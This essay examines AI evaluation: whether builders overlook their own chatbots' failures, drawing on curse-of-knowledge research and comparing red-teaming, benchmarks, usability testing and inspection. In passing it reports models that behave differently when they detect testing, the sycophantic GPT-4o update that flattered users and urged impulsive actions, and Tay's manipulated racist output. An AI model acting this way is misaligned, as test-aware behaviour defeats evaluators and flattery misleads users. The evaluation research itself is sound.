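# Why builders miss their own systems' failures, and what that means for AI evaluation

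## What it takes to find a failure, and who does the looking

AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system to find out what it can do and where it fails. Most of the systems that companies now test are large language models or products built on them, such as chatbots. These models learn from enormous amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Because people can type anything into a chatbot, testers cannot try every input. They have to choose, and their choices determine which failures they find before release and which ones customers encounter later.

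The people choosing are often the people who built the system. A builder, meaning anyone who designed, trained or tuned it or wrote its specification, knows how people are supposed to use it. People who know something tend to overestimate how much others know or will understand, a hazard psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Researchers dispute whether this leads builders to overlook failures that strangers run into, and whether strangers would be any better at finding them.

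"Failure" has a broad meaning in that dispute. A behavioural failure is any output or action that is wrong, harmful or unhelpful to the user, whether or not anyone tried to cause it. A chatbot fails if it gives a determined attacker the recipe for a poison, and also if it sends a traveller to the wrong airport.

### How companies test a system

Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) set out a testing programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*. They adopt a standard definition of evaluation as systematically determining how far something meets its specified criteria. A builder usually specifies those criteria. A failure that no criterion covers can happen during an evaluation without affecting the score.

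The cheapest evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions. Every system gets the same tasks, so anyone can compare the scores. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a benchmark no longer separates models once many of them approach the top score, and that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently than they would with real users. Schwartz and colleagues add that a model may have seen the test questions in its training data, which inflates its score. A fixed set also contains only the situations its writers thought of.

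Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail. According to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), the practice began in military war games, where a team played the enemy to expose weak points in a plan, and later spread to computer security. Unlike a benchmark, a red team can adapt by following up on an answer that looks shaky. Much of the work is now automated. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated and 38 manual. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that automation blurs the line between red-teaming and benchmarking. A program that sends the same list of hostile requests to every model is close to a benchmark. A clean result also doesn't prove much. Bengio and colleagues warn that red teams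 frequently miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

Other methods test the system with its users. In a usability test, researchers watch people from the intended audience attempt real tasks and record where they fail. In field testing, ordinary people use the system for ordinary purposes while researchers record the results. The terms overlap in practice. NIST, for example, counts usability studies as a kind of field testing in its 2024 guidance on generative AI. For finding failures, the important difference is who chooses the tasks. The researcher usually sets them in a usability test and can leave out awkward ones, whereas users bring their own to a field test. In an inspection, a reviewer looks for faults without involving users, as an accessibility specialist might by reading a hundred of a chatbot's answers.

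The *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes red-teaming from field testing. A red team finds out how many violations it can produce and under what conditions the safeguards hold. A field test measures how often people come across helpful or harmful output in regular use. A red team can therefore show that a failure is possible without learning much about how common it is, and a small field test may miss a rare failure.

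### Who does the testing

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a release went wrong, gives a fairly full account of how the company checks a model before launch. The company runs the model through sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and other abilities. Its own experts then spend a good deal of time talking to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI describes these experts as experienced model designers who have internalised its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, so they are builders or something very close. For its most advanced models and for risky new products, the company adds red teams from inside and outside. Finally, it runs an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and looking at their ratings and patterns of use.

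Other companies do much the same. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), the leading laboratories use both in-house and external red-team specialists before release. Customers may also take part. Some had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and ran their own tests before it launched in June 2026.

Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and the general public are further from the builders. The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed range from those that stated no expertise requirement to those that recruited licensed professionals and security practitioners. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 red-teaming event that any US resident aged eighteen or over could join online; 457 people enrolled.

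### Four steps at which a failure can slip through

Suppose a travel company is about to release a chatbot that plans city trips. The chatbot treats every metro station with a lift as wheelchair accessible, but at a few stations the lift goes only as far as the ticket hall, and the only way to the platform is by stairs. A wheelchair user sent to one of these stations will be stranded. The company can miss this fault in four ways.

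**Nobody tries the input that triggers the failure.** The testers of a travel chatbot ask about museums, budgets and late flights, and no one mentions a wheelchair. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teams inside organisations, suggests why. The red teamers often had no direct contact with users and only a vague idea of who the vulnerable ones were; one spoke of "teenagers whose psychological status can be impacted". Testers who know so little about users will find it hard, though not impossible, to think of the questions those users would ask. In a pilot evaluation of travel chatbots, NIST (2025) used a script of five questions, one of which mentions a friend in a wheelchair.

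A tester can try the right kind of request and still not trigger the failure. They might ask for a wheelchair route to a station where the lift does reach the platform, get a correct answer and move on. Or the fault might appear only when the traveller mentions the wheelchair at the start and changes the destination ten messages later. Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer is weak evidence that the fault is absent. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, a program attacked five models with requests for harmful content. Its initial prompts did not work, and after it had refined them, fewer than one attempt in five succeeded, however broadly or narrowly the instructions described the harm. A tester who tried once and stopped would usually have seen nothing wrong. Developers train models to refuse such requests, however, so a fault like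 the one with the lifts may be much easier to trigger, or harder.

The line between these two steps depends on how finely we distinguish inputs, since every untried wording is in a sense an untried input. Together the steps make up elicitation, or making a failure happen, which is half of finding it; the other half is recognition.

**The tester does not recognise the failure.** This time the chatbot confidently and courteously recommends one of the bad stations. The tester, who has never had to think about stairs, finds the answer clear and complete and marks it as a pass. Schwartz and colleagues planned to measure such misses by comparing what users reported noticing in a questionnaire with trained assessors' labels of the same conversation. They call the difference the exposure-perception gap.

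The metro station failure can be checked against a fact, but other failures depend on judgement. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reports earlier work in which red-teamers from the stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Whether a company counts a conversation as a failure may therefore depend on who reads the transcript, though the ratings don't show which group was right.

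**Somebody recognises the failure and nothing happens.** The tester sees that the route is wrong and says so in the comments box, but the company's form counts only offensive or dangerous answers, and nobody reads the comments. Or a manager reads them, but sees an excellent average score and releases the chatbot anyway.

Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But results on the question sets looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI launched the update. It began to withdraw the update within days and later called the launch the wrong decision. The testers' warning was easier to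 overrule because they had only partly recognised the problem. Some had worried more about tone and style, nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and the company had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked it.

Because each step depends on the one before, the chances multiply. Suppose the company gets each of the four steps right 80% of the time. It then acts on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of its failures. If it finds testers who try every relevant input, the share rises only to about 51%. If nobody acts on reports, the share is zero whoever does the testing.

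### Three kinds of knowledge

The terms "naive" and "expert" each conflate three things a tester may or may not have, which makes it hard to say which kind of tester does better at each step.

Finding a failure draws on three kinds of expertise. The first is knowledge of the system, including how it works, what its specification demands and where its safeguards are. The second is skill in testing, which includes knowing the usual tricks, varying a prompt methodically and persisting after a polite refusal. The third is knowledge of the subject, whether that is medicine, tax law or getting about a city in a wheelchair. A person can easily have one without the others. Many professional red-teamers are strong in testing but weak in the subject. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most red-teamers employed by companies have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical,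 legal or ethical matters. A wheelchair user who has never heard of red-teaming knows the subject well but lacks skill in testing.

The usual labels hide this. NIST divides red teams into the general public, experts, mixtures of the two, and teams of humans and AI. Its examples of expertise are medicine, biotechnology and cybersecurity, so a physician and a security specialist fall under the same heading, though the physician may never have tested software and the security specialist may know no medicine. The label "public" can mislead too. Kennedy and colleagues opened their exercise to everyone but specifically invited AI researchers and security professionals, so some of the 457 participants were far from novices.

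A "naive tester" here means someone with no inside knowledge of the system and no training in testing AI, though they may know a lot about their own life or trade. An expert tester is trained to find faults, and a domain expert knows the subject. One person can be both. The likely testers for the travel chatbot compare roughly as follows.

| Tester | Knowledge of the system | Skill in testing | Knowledge of wheelchair travel |
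|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | High | Varies | Usually low |
| Employee from another team | Some | Usually low | Usually low |
| Outside red-teamer | Low, unless the company shares details | High | Usually low |
| Accessibility adviser (domain expert) | None | Usually low | High |
| Crowd worker | None | Low, improving with practice | Varies, and the company rarely knows |
| Wheelchair user from the public | None | None | High |

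An automated attacker is hard to place in such a table. It can keep trying indefinitely, but its targets depend on the model that drives it and the instructions a person wrote.

This distinction affects what an experiment can show. A study that compares security professionals with crowd workers varies skill in testing but keeps knowledge of the system roughly constant, since neither group built it. It therefore cannot show that builders miss their own systems' failures. A study that compares builders with users varies knowledge of the subject, knowledge of the system and skill in testing all at once, so any of them could explain a difference between the groups. Knowledge of the subject probably helps most with thinking of an input and recognising a bad answer, and skill in testing with provoking the failure. Knowledge of the system could help or hinder, because a builder knows where the system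 is weak but may be so used to what a sensible user would ask that they overlook other inputs.

People disagree about what a company should care about most when testing its AI systems. Public exercises like the one Kennedy and colleagues describe rest on the view that an outside perspective matters most, because people who do not share the builders' assumptions will try things, and object to things, that the builders never considered. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) represents the view that expertise matters most, because AI systems fail in new ways that take specialised techniques to trigger. Feffer and colleagues support the view that the set-up of the test matters most, because the instructions testers receive strongly influence what they look for and therefore what they find.

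## The case that builders cannot see what strangers see

Supporters of public testing can cite a fairly large body of research on the curse of knowledge. Psychologists have measured it since the 1970s, mostly in students and mostly with tasks unrelated to computers. Applying their findings to chatbot testing needs more argument than it usually gets.

### What happens when people try to ignore what they know

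Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, reports three experiments that he first published in 1975. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One passage described a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. Some students got only the passage, while others also got a sentence stating how the campaign ended. Fischhoff gave different groups different endings, so most of the endings were false. Students with only the passage gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they were told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

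That inflation might be sensible learning, since a British victory is also evidence of how strong the British were. But Fischhoff then asked 80 new students to answer as if they had not known the outcome, and the inflation fell only to 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of students elsewhere who had never learned the outcome, and the inflation was 8.7 points. Neither drop was statistically significant. The third experiment comes closest to a builder's position, because the participants knew something and had to judge how things looked to people who did not.

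Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage on the Gurkhas mentions that British officers became cautious only after some bad defeats. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among students who were given no outcome. Ratings from students who were trying to disregard the outcome shifted in a similar way. Something similar could happen to a builder who reads a user's question already knowing which details the chatbot needs.

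Economists gave the bias its present name. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, wanted to know whether money, feedback or competition would make it disappear. They had 51 students read reports on eight real but obscure companies and predict each company's earnings for 1980. Other students saw the same reports with the actual earnings filled in, and earned money for guessing the first group's average prediction. To guess well, they had to ignore the extra number. The economists modelled what people do instead as a mixture:

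informed person's guess = w × actual earnings + (1 − w) × uninformed group's prediction

The weight w measures the curse of knowledge. It is 0 for someone who sets the extra knowledge aside completely and 1 for someone who assumes that everybody shares it. If the uninformed group predicted earnings of $3.00 a share and the company earned $4.00, an informed person who guesses that the group predicted $3.50 has a w of 0.5.

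Students who had seen the actual earnings were biased on average, as shown by a positive w. Students who made the same guesses without seeing the earnings scattered around the right answer with no consistent bias, so the bias came from the knowledge rather than the difficulty of guessing. Feedback made no clear difference. The 13 students who learned the right answer after each guess did about as badly as the 19 who never learned it.

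Trading did help. Two groups of nine students bought and sold assets that paid out whatever the uninformed group had predicted, so a trader swayed by the real earnings would misprice them. After trading, their guesses showed about half the bias of people guessing alone, although the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Camerer and colleagues suggest that the less biased traders had a fair idea that they were less biased and were slightly more active, which made the others less biased too. Testing teams rarely have anything like this market, where a tester who suspects that users will struggle could bet on it.

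The groups were small. The economists concluded that incentives do not reduce the curse, but their design cannot show this because they had no unpaid group for comparison. Epley, Keysar and colleagues found in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* that people's bias towards their own view shrank when accuracy earned a reward and grew under time pressure. The two results are compatible if payment weakens the bias without removing it.

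The best-known demonstration comes from Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral research at Stanford, in which some people tapped the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while others tried to name it. In the familiar account, repeated in *Tappers and Listeners* on the sermon-illustration site The Pastor's Workshop, listeners named only three of 120 tapped songs (2.5%), although the tappers are supposed to have predicted about 50%. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, which the listeners could not. This evidence is also the shakiest, because most readers know the figures only from retellings of an unpublished thesis. *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005) supports the same point with five experiments, in which people tended to overestimate how well they could communicate by e-mail, without gesture or intonation.

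Pamela Hinds studied a question closer to product design in *The Curse of Expertise* (1999). She asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. The most experienced people predicted worst, underestimating the time, and the pattern held in a second study in which Hinds varied people's expertise experimentally. Techniques meant to correct the underestimates did little for the experts. People with a moderate amount of experience may have been the best predictors, which would mean that good predictors need not be complete novices. Hinds tested predictions of how long novices would take, not where they would go wrong, so whether developers can predict novices' errors needs separate evidence.

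### Two explanations

Psychologists have proposed two mechanisms, and they have different consequences for a builder who wants to do better.

One possible explanation is that builders fail to set aside what they know. According to Epley and colleagues, people start from their own view and adjust away from it step by step, usually stopping too soon. That would explain why their participants took longer to say that another person would perceive something differently than to say that the person would perceive it similarly, and why hurrying them increased the bias toward their own view.

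The second mechanism is a mistake about fluency, the ease with which something comes to mind. Familiar material feels easy, and people take that ease as a sign that the material is obvious to everyone. Susan Birch and colleagues tested this in 2017 by showing students factual questions without the answers. These students later gave higher estimates of how many of their peers would know the answers than students who had never seen the questions. They had no answers to set aside, so the first mechanism cannot explain their higher estimates.

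A builder may know that a travel chatbot handles wheelchair routes properly only if the traveller mentions the wheelchair in the first message. Because this is a definite fact, the builder can write it down, ask whether a stranger would know it, and correct for it, given enough time and a reason to bother. Fluency, the ease that comes from repeated exposure, is harder to correct for because there is no such fact to write down. After reading the chatbot's opening message fifty times, the builder finds it clear, and another careful reading may make it seem clearer still. If fluency is the larger part of the problem, conscientious builders who try to make up for their bias by studying the product harder could be making the bias worse.

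Outside a laboratory, people usually become familiar with a subject as they learn facts about it. The same happened to the participants in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, who studied trivia questions over several rounds and estimated each time how many novices would know the answers.

People are poor at noticing either mechanism in themselves. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (*Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, 2006) ran three experiments in which participants valued extra information for predicting how uninformed people would do, even when having it lowered their own earnings. Warnings don't seem to help either. Rüdiger Pohl and Wolfgang Hell found in 1996 that telling people about hindsight bias did not reduce it. A company therefore gains little by giving its engineers a talk on the curse of knowledge if they then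 keep testing as before.

### How large the effect is

The size of the bias is disputed, and the dispute centres on a story that Susan Birch and Paul Bloom used in the original experiment, published in 2007. Participants read that Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges the containers so that a red one stands where the blue one had been. Participants then estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first. Vicki doesn't know about the move, so the violin's real position should not affect the estimates. But participants who read that it was in the red container put the chance of her looking there first at 34%, compared with 23% among those who read only that it was in "another container".

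As *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* points out, adults understand that other people can be mistaken. They still apply that understanding badly when they know the answer themselves. But Birch and Bloom found no significant bias when the violin was in a purple container, in a spot where Vicki had no reason to look. Private knowledge seemed to distort judgement only when it pointed to something that an uninformed person might plausibly do anyway. If that is right, a builder would be most at risk of this bias when the correct route through a product also seems natural.

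Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment seven times with 3,074 people. The usual measure of such an effect is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. The effect of knowing where the violin was had a d of 0.469 in Birch and Bloom's data and 0.20 in the seven repeats combined. In a randomly chosen pair of one informed and one uninformed participant, the informed one would rate red higher than the uninformed one about 63% of the time under the first figure and 56% under the second. If knowledge had no effect, this would happen 50% of the time.

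The original study had about 50 people in each group, which gave it roughly a 17% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.20. An 80% chance would require 394 people per group. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt doubt that an effect that small matters much in everyday life. They also question whether the task measures the curse of knowledge at all. In two of their seven experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container also rated red higher than uninformed people did, and knowing about purple should not raise anyone's rating of red.

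In *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, Farrar and Ostojić (2018) ran three experiments with 1,308 people and found a bias between the earlier estimates. They put d at 0.31, or 0.39 when they calculated it from the raw ratings as the earlier studies had done. They suspected that people project their own knowledge mainly onto others like themselves, which might explain the low figure in the repeats, where the participants were ethnically mixed. To test this, they varied whether the character looking for the hidden object was a person of the participant's own background, a West African or a dog. Participants were about as biased about the dog as about the person like themselves. When Farrar and Ostojić added data from an earlier German study, however, the bias did look smaller towards outsiders. Builders may make some allowance for users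 who are plainly unlike them, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on this.

The curse of knowledge is probably real, and in the violin task it is small to moderate. It is hard to say how large it would be for builders. Participants held a single fact for a few minutes, whereas a builder may hold thousands for months and have the fluency that comes with them. But a builder also has time, colleagues and a salary that depends partly on getting it right, and can watch users, while participants had no way to check their guesses about Vicki.

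### From misjudging people to missing faults

The participants in all these experiments were making predictions about other people. Testers, at least some of the time, instead look at what a system produced and decide whether it is wrong. A musician can badly overestimate how many listeners will recognise a tapped song and still hear a wrong note in it. None of these experiments asked anyone to find a fault, so they cannot by themselves show that builders overlook faults.

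Part of the reply is that testing involves a lot of prediction. To choose inputs for the travel chatbot, a builder has to imagine what strangers will type, including vague, misspelled and misinformed messages the builder would never write. To judge whether an answer is clear, the builder has to imagine reading it without knowing what it was supposed to mean. The curse of knowledge could distort both guesses. It is much less likely to hide a plain factual error. If the chatbot sends a traveller to a station that closed last year, a builder who checks the station will find out, however well they know the software.

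Proofreading offers a more direct test, because it involves real faults and the people who made them. *The Generation Effect in Reading and Proofreading* (Meredyth Daneman and Murray Stainton, 1993) compared how well students found errors in their own essays and in essays by others. The students missed more in their own, probably because writers know what a sentence is meant to say and partly read that instead of the words on the page. Here the author's knowledge makes errors harder to find, which the prediction experiments did not show.

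The parallel with AI is imperfect, though, because builders do not compose a chatbot's answers the way a writer composes an essay. The answers come out of training and regularly surprise the people who did it. A builder reading one for the first time is in some ways more like an editor reading a stranger's draft than an author checking their own. The parallel holds better for what builders do write, such as the specification, the standing instructions to the model and the rules for grading its answers.

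Glenford Myers had made a related argument about ordinary software in *The Art of Software Testing* (1979), which became a standard textbook. He advised programmers to avoid testing their own programs because, after weeks of building something, people find it hard to switch to trying to break it. He also argued that a programmer who misunderstood what the program was supposed to do will probably take the same misunderstanding into the tests.

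Suppose the specification tells the metro chatbot to recommend only "accessible" stations, and the engineer takes this to mean stations with a lift. The engineer builds the chatbot around a list of lifts, then writes a test that asks for wheelchair routes to 200 stations and compares the answers with the same list. The chatbot passes all 200, including the stations where the lift stops at the ticket hall. More tests of this kind would not reveal the mistake, because the test and the chatbot share it. An AI company can repeat this problem on a larger scale by training a model to satisfy a set of grading rules and then evaluating it with the same rules.

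Myers reasoned as a practitioner and did not run an experiment comparing programmers with outsiders. He also thought that the original programmer is usually the best person to fix a fault once someone has found it. But his argument about the shared mistake is sound, and it does not depend on how large the curse of knowledge turns out to be. The curse comes from knowing something true that others don't, which is a different problem from believing something false, as Myers's programmer does.

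His argument also gives naive testers less support than it may seem to. Catching the shared mistake takes someone who reads the specification independently, such as a professional tester or an engineer from another team. Either might ask whether the lift goes all the way down. But if everyone in the company takes "accessible" to mean "has a lift", a second engineer will make the same mistake, and the company needs somebody who knows more about getting around in a wheelchair.

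### What users know and builders do not

A second argument for outsiders has little to do with the curse. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) describe how people discover a system's harmful behaviour in everyday use. In their account, users are valuable because they bring circumstances, habits and cultural knowledge that the builders lack.

The main example in Shen and colleagues' paper is the tool Twitter used to crop pictures automatically. A researcher named Madland posted an image of himself with a Black colleague whose face Zoom's software had failed to recognise. Twitter's preview cropped the colleague out and showed only Madland. Other users posted their own test pictures, built on one another's results and sometimes offered evidence against bias. Twitter said it had tested the tool for bias before using it. According to Shen and colleagues, those tests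 missed the problem because people used the tool in ways the team had not anticipated.

According to an earlier finding, a team that built image-captioning software spent many months looking for gender and racial bias and reducing it. The team learned only after release that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". Deep knowledge of machine learning would not have helped the team catch this error, but anybody who attends a mosque would have seen it at once.

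In other cases the users had a stake in the result. Small business owners jointly investigated whether Yelp's review filter worked against businesses that did not buy its advertising. Users of Booking.com scrutinised its rating system after noticing unexpected scores. Alciné, a programmer, found that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends as gorillas, and Sweeney, a researcher, began a study of online advertising after finding her own name next to a suggestion that she had an arrest record. All of them could check the output against facts about themselves or their friends that an engineer looking at the same screen would not have known.

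Shen and colleagues describe a common pattern in such cases: someone notices a problem and makes it known, others propose explanations and test them on the system, and ideally the company fixes it. They think the process works best when users with varied experience do this together. They contrast it with hiring crowd workers, who typically carry out separate tasks designed by a researcher and may not resemble the people who use the system. On this view, an exercise can include many outsiders and still miss what users would find, because the organisers decided in advance what everyone should look at.

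Not all of their examples depend on users knowing something about their own lives that the builder doesn't. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and in less than a day users had it producing racist and misogynistic messages, so Microsoft shut it down. Those users behaved in a way that Microsoft had not foreseen, and an experienced attacker might well have done the same before the launch.

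The cases are limited evidence that users see more than builders. Each became a case because users found something and enough people heard about it. Nobody has counted the false alarms, or the failures that millions of users encountered without noticing. Several of the everyday users were researchers or programmers with the skill to investigate problems they had first noticed through their own experience. The paper is an exploratory study of selected cases, and it does not compare users and builders working on the same task for the same number of hours.

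Because users far outnumber builders, they will find some failures that builders miss even if they are no more perceptive. Suppose a chatbot fails once in every 100,000 conversations, in a way that anyone would recognise. A team that holds 1,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, while a million conversations after release will produce about ten examples. Users find these failures only after somebody has suffered from them. Scale is a weaker explanation for the captioning error, because a builder who thought of photographing a mosque could have found it in a minute.

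Builders may thus miss failures because they know too much or because they know too little, and the remedies are different. Someone who finds the chatbot's opening message clear because they wrote it needs a reader who has never seen it. Almost any outsider will do, including an employee from down the corridor. But after two weeks of testing, the newcomer has learned how to phrase requests so that the chatbot understands them, and the company has to find another newcomer. Testers who are thoroughly trained in how the product works lose their fresh view even sooner.

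An engineer who does not know that some lifts stop at the ticket hall gets no help from a newcomer who does not know it either. The engineer needs a wheelchair user, or someone else who knows the stations, and that person will still remember the stairs after a year of testing the chatbot. Builders can also learn what their users know, which is far easier than forgetting what they already know. The engineer can interview travellers and write what they report into every later test.

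An open call to the public mixes the two remedies. Everyone who answers is new to the product, but only a few will have any particular piece of knowledge that the builders lack. If one person in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a panel of twenty people chosen at random has about an 18% chance of including at least one wheelchair user, so it would be cheaper to invite one directly.

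## The case for expert testers who know the system

Some usability studies ask people to find faults, which the experiments on the curse of knowledge do not. In these studies, people with different training examined the same product, and researchers counted the problems each person reported. Trained people usually reported more. Supporters of expert testing conclude that finding faults is a skill, and that a newcomer without it can look straight at a fault and not notice it.

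### What trained inspectors find

Most of these studies used heuristic evaluation, in which a reviewer compares an interface with a short list of accepted principles, such as using terms familiar to users and preventing errors. *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces* (Nielsen and Molich, 1990) reports four experiments in which individual reviewers found only 20% to 51% of the problems.

Nielsen (1992), in *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, looked at how much reviewers' training helps. His reviewers read a printed exchange in which a customer tries to move $1,000 from savings to checking through a bank's automated telephone line. After keying in a ten-digit account number, entering the amount in cents and confirming the transfer, the customer hears "You do not have access to use this function." The transfer fails because the customer never authorised the bank to accept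 transfers by phone.

Nielsen gave this exchange to 31 computer science students with no training in interface design, 19 usability specialists, and 14 usability specialists who had also worked on telephone systems. The final list contained 16 problems. The table covers some of them and shows what share of each group found each one.

| Problem | Students | Usability specialists | Telephone specialists |
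|---|---|---|---|
| The error message comes much too late | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Customers must enter the amount in cents | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| The error message does not explain what to do next | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| The menu gives each number before the option it stands for | 3% | 11% | 71% |
| The system reads account numbers in pairs of digits | 6% | 47% | 79% |
| Average over all 16 problems | 22% | 41% | 60% |

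Much of the telephone specialists' lead over the other specialists came from five problems that matter mainly on the phone. For example, a caller who hears "three for transfers" has to remember the number before knowing whether it will be needed. The same order causes no trouble on a screen, so specialists who had worked only with screens had little reason to object to it. Knowing this kind of product clearly helped, but Nielsen did not include a group who had built the bank's system, so his results cannot show how well builders inspect their own work.

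The percentages also depend on who wrote the list of problems. Nielsen compiled it from the reviewers' reports and his own, without testing the system on customers, and his own first version lacked six of the 16 problems. Some of the 16 might never trouble a caller. For example, 57% of the telephone specialists noticed that the system says "press" in one place and "enter" in another, but no student did. Nielsen argues that such small inconsistencies are real problems even when no user test reveals them, because delays of less than a second add up in a system that people use all day. That is reasonable, but a bank with little time would care more about the three worst problems, and more than half the students found each of those.

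Experience does not always help. In *Perspective-based Usability Inspection*, Zhang, Basili and Shneiderman had 24 professionals inspect two versions of a web form and found no strong correlation between their web experience and the number of problems they reported. The paper also describes a study by Desurvire in which inspectors with little usability experience each found about 8% of the problems in a phone-based interface, while software developers found about 16%.

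*User Interface Evaluation in the Real World* (Jeffries, Miller and colleagues, 1991) compared four ways of evaluating HP-VUE, a graphical interface to Unix that Hewlett-Packard was preparing to release. Four interface specialists inspected it over two weeks, alongside their other work. A usability professional watched six PC users who did not know Unix attempt ten tasks. Two teams of three software engineers used more structured methods. One team checked the interface against 62 written guidelines, and the other walked through typical tasks step by step.

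The specialists reported 105 problems, the user test produced 31, and each team of engineers reported 35. The specialists spent 35 hours, including the time to learn the product, while the user test took 199. Seven raters graded every problem for severity. Of the problems the specialists reported, 52 fell in the mildest third, compared with two from the user test. But the specialists also found more of the problems in the most severe third, with 28 compared with 18 from the user test.

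These figures compare four specialists working separately with one professional running one test. No specialist found more than 42 problems alone, so the lead would have been much smaller with only one specialist. Jeffries and colleagues also merged duplicate reports within each method but not between methods, so they may have counted some faults twice in their total of 206. The guidelines and the walkthrough are meant for a product's own developers, but HP-VUE's designers were not available and other engineers took their place, so the study does not show how the builders would have done.

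### What a user test asks of the user

Defenders of naive testers can reply that Nielsen gave his students the wrong job. They had to read a dialogue and explain what was wrong with it. In a usability test, as Nielsen explains in *How to Conduct a Heuristic Evaluation*, the observer interprets what the users do, so the users don't need to know anything about interface design. A bank customer who types 1000 and transfers ten dollars by mistake shows the observer the problem with entering amounts in cents without having to explain it.

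In a usability test, therefore, the user makes the failure happen and the observer recognises it. The students' 22% measures how well untrained people do both at once on paper, so a company can infer little from it about what it would learn by watching them. Lauesen and Musgrove (2005), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, note that ordinary users asked to review a set of screens may be too confused to express the problems they have. Somebody watching them attempt a task would find the same confusion useful.

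In the HP-VUE test, for example, one participant accidentally deleted their home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files, and could not log in again. Jeffries and colleagues thought it would be hard to think of a guideline or prepared task that would expose this fault unless its author already had the fault in mind. They do not report whether the four specialists also found it.

Inspectors seem to miss more when they cannot use the product. According to Lauesen and Musgrove, reviewers of early mock-ups find only about half the problems that real users meet, and about half of the problems they report trouble few users or none. The gap may close when inspectors have a working product. Lauesen and Musgrove analysed an exercise in which 17 leading usability teams evaluated a New York hotel's booking site, which had been in daily use for about a year. Eight teams inspected it and nine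 ran user tests. Both groups found 72 of the 145 problems, the user-test teams alone found another 39, and the inspectors alone found the other 34. The two groups did not differ significantly, in statistical terms, in how likely they were to detect a given problem. The inspectors could try real tasks on the live site, so they partly acted as their own test users.

All 17 teams were experts, though, including those that watched users. The exercise therefore compares two ways of using experts. A company that gives up inspection still needs a skilled observer. In *Training software developers and designers to conduct usability evaluations*, Skov and Stage (2009) examined how quickly people can learn that skill. They gave 234 first-year university students, mostly from design courses and some from a software course, 40 hours of teaching in usability testing. The students then formed 36 teams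 and tested Microsoft's e-mail site Hotmail on one another. Skov and Stage compared their reports with those of eight mostly professional teams that had tested the same site from the same instructions.

The students learned to run a test fairly well. The researchers judged their tasks to be as good as the professionals', but the student teams found 7.9 problems on average and the professional teams found 21.0. Among the student teams, how well a team ran its test had little to do with how many problems it found. That suggests the students were worse at recognising problems, since their users were presumably struggling in much the same ways as the professionals' users. The professional teams varied widely, finding from seven to 44 problems, so the weakest found slightly fewer than the average student team. A larger share of student teams than of professional teams also noticed that users could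 not find out how to change their password.

Skov and Stage hoped that such a course would let developers evaluate their own products, but their students tested somebody else's. They also report that Hotmail's own usability team, on seeing the professional findings, said only 4% were new. If so, outsiders had told the company very little it didn't know. But hindsight may have inflated the team's sense of how much it already knew, so the true figure could be higher. The company had also been slow to act on known problems. Skov and Stage taught with the site before and after their study, and students kept finding the same ones.

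### Who can tell that an answer is bad

A usability test works because observers can see people hesitate, click the wrong thing or give up. A chatbot can fail without any of these signs. If it confidently gives a wrong dose or an out-of-date tax rule, the user may thank it and leave, and an observer who knows no medicine or tax law will record a success. The reply on behalf of Nielsen's students is weaker for AI than for telephone banking because often neither the user nor the observer knows that the answer is wrong.

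*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system that collects people's notes on how their conversations with language models turned out. One user asked for 25 reputable and up-to-date sources and found only four of them useful. This was the only report of its kind, but the paper argues that the true rate is almost certainly higher, because users who accept an answer they cannot verify have no reason to report it. The reports also include subtle errors that anyone without knowledge of the subject would miss.

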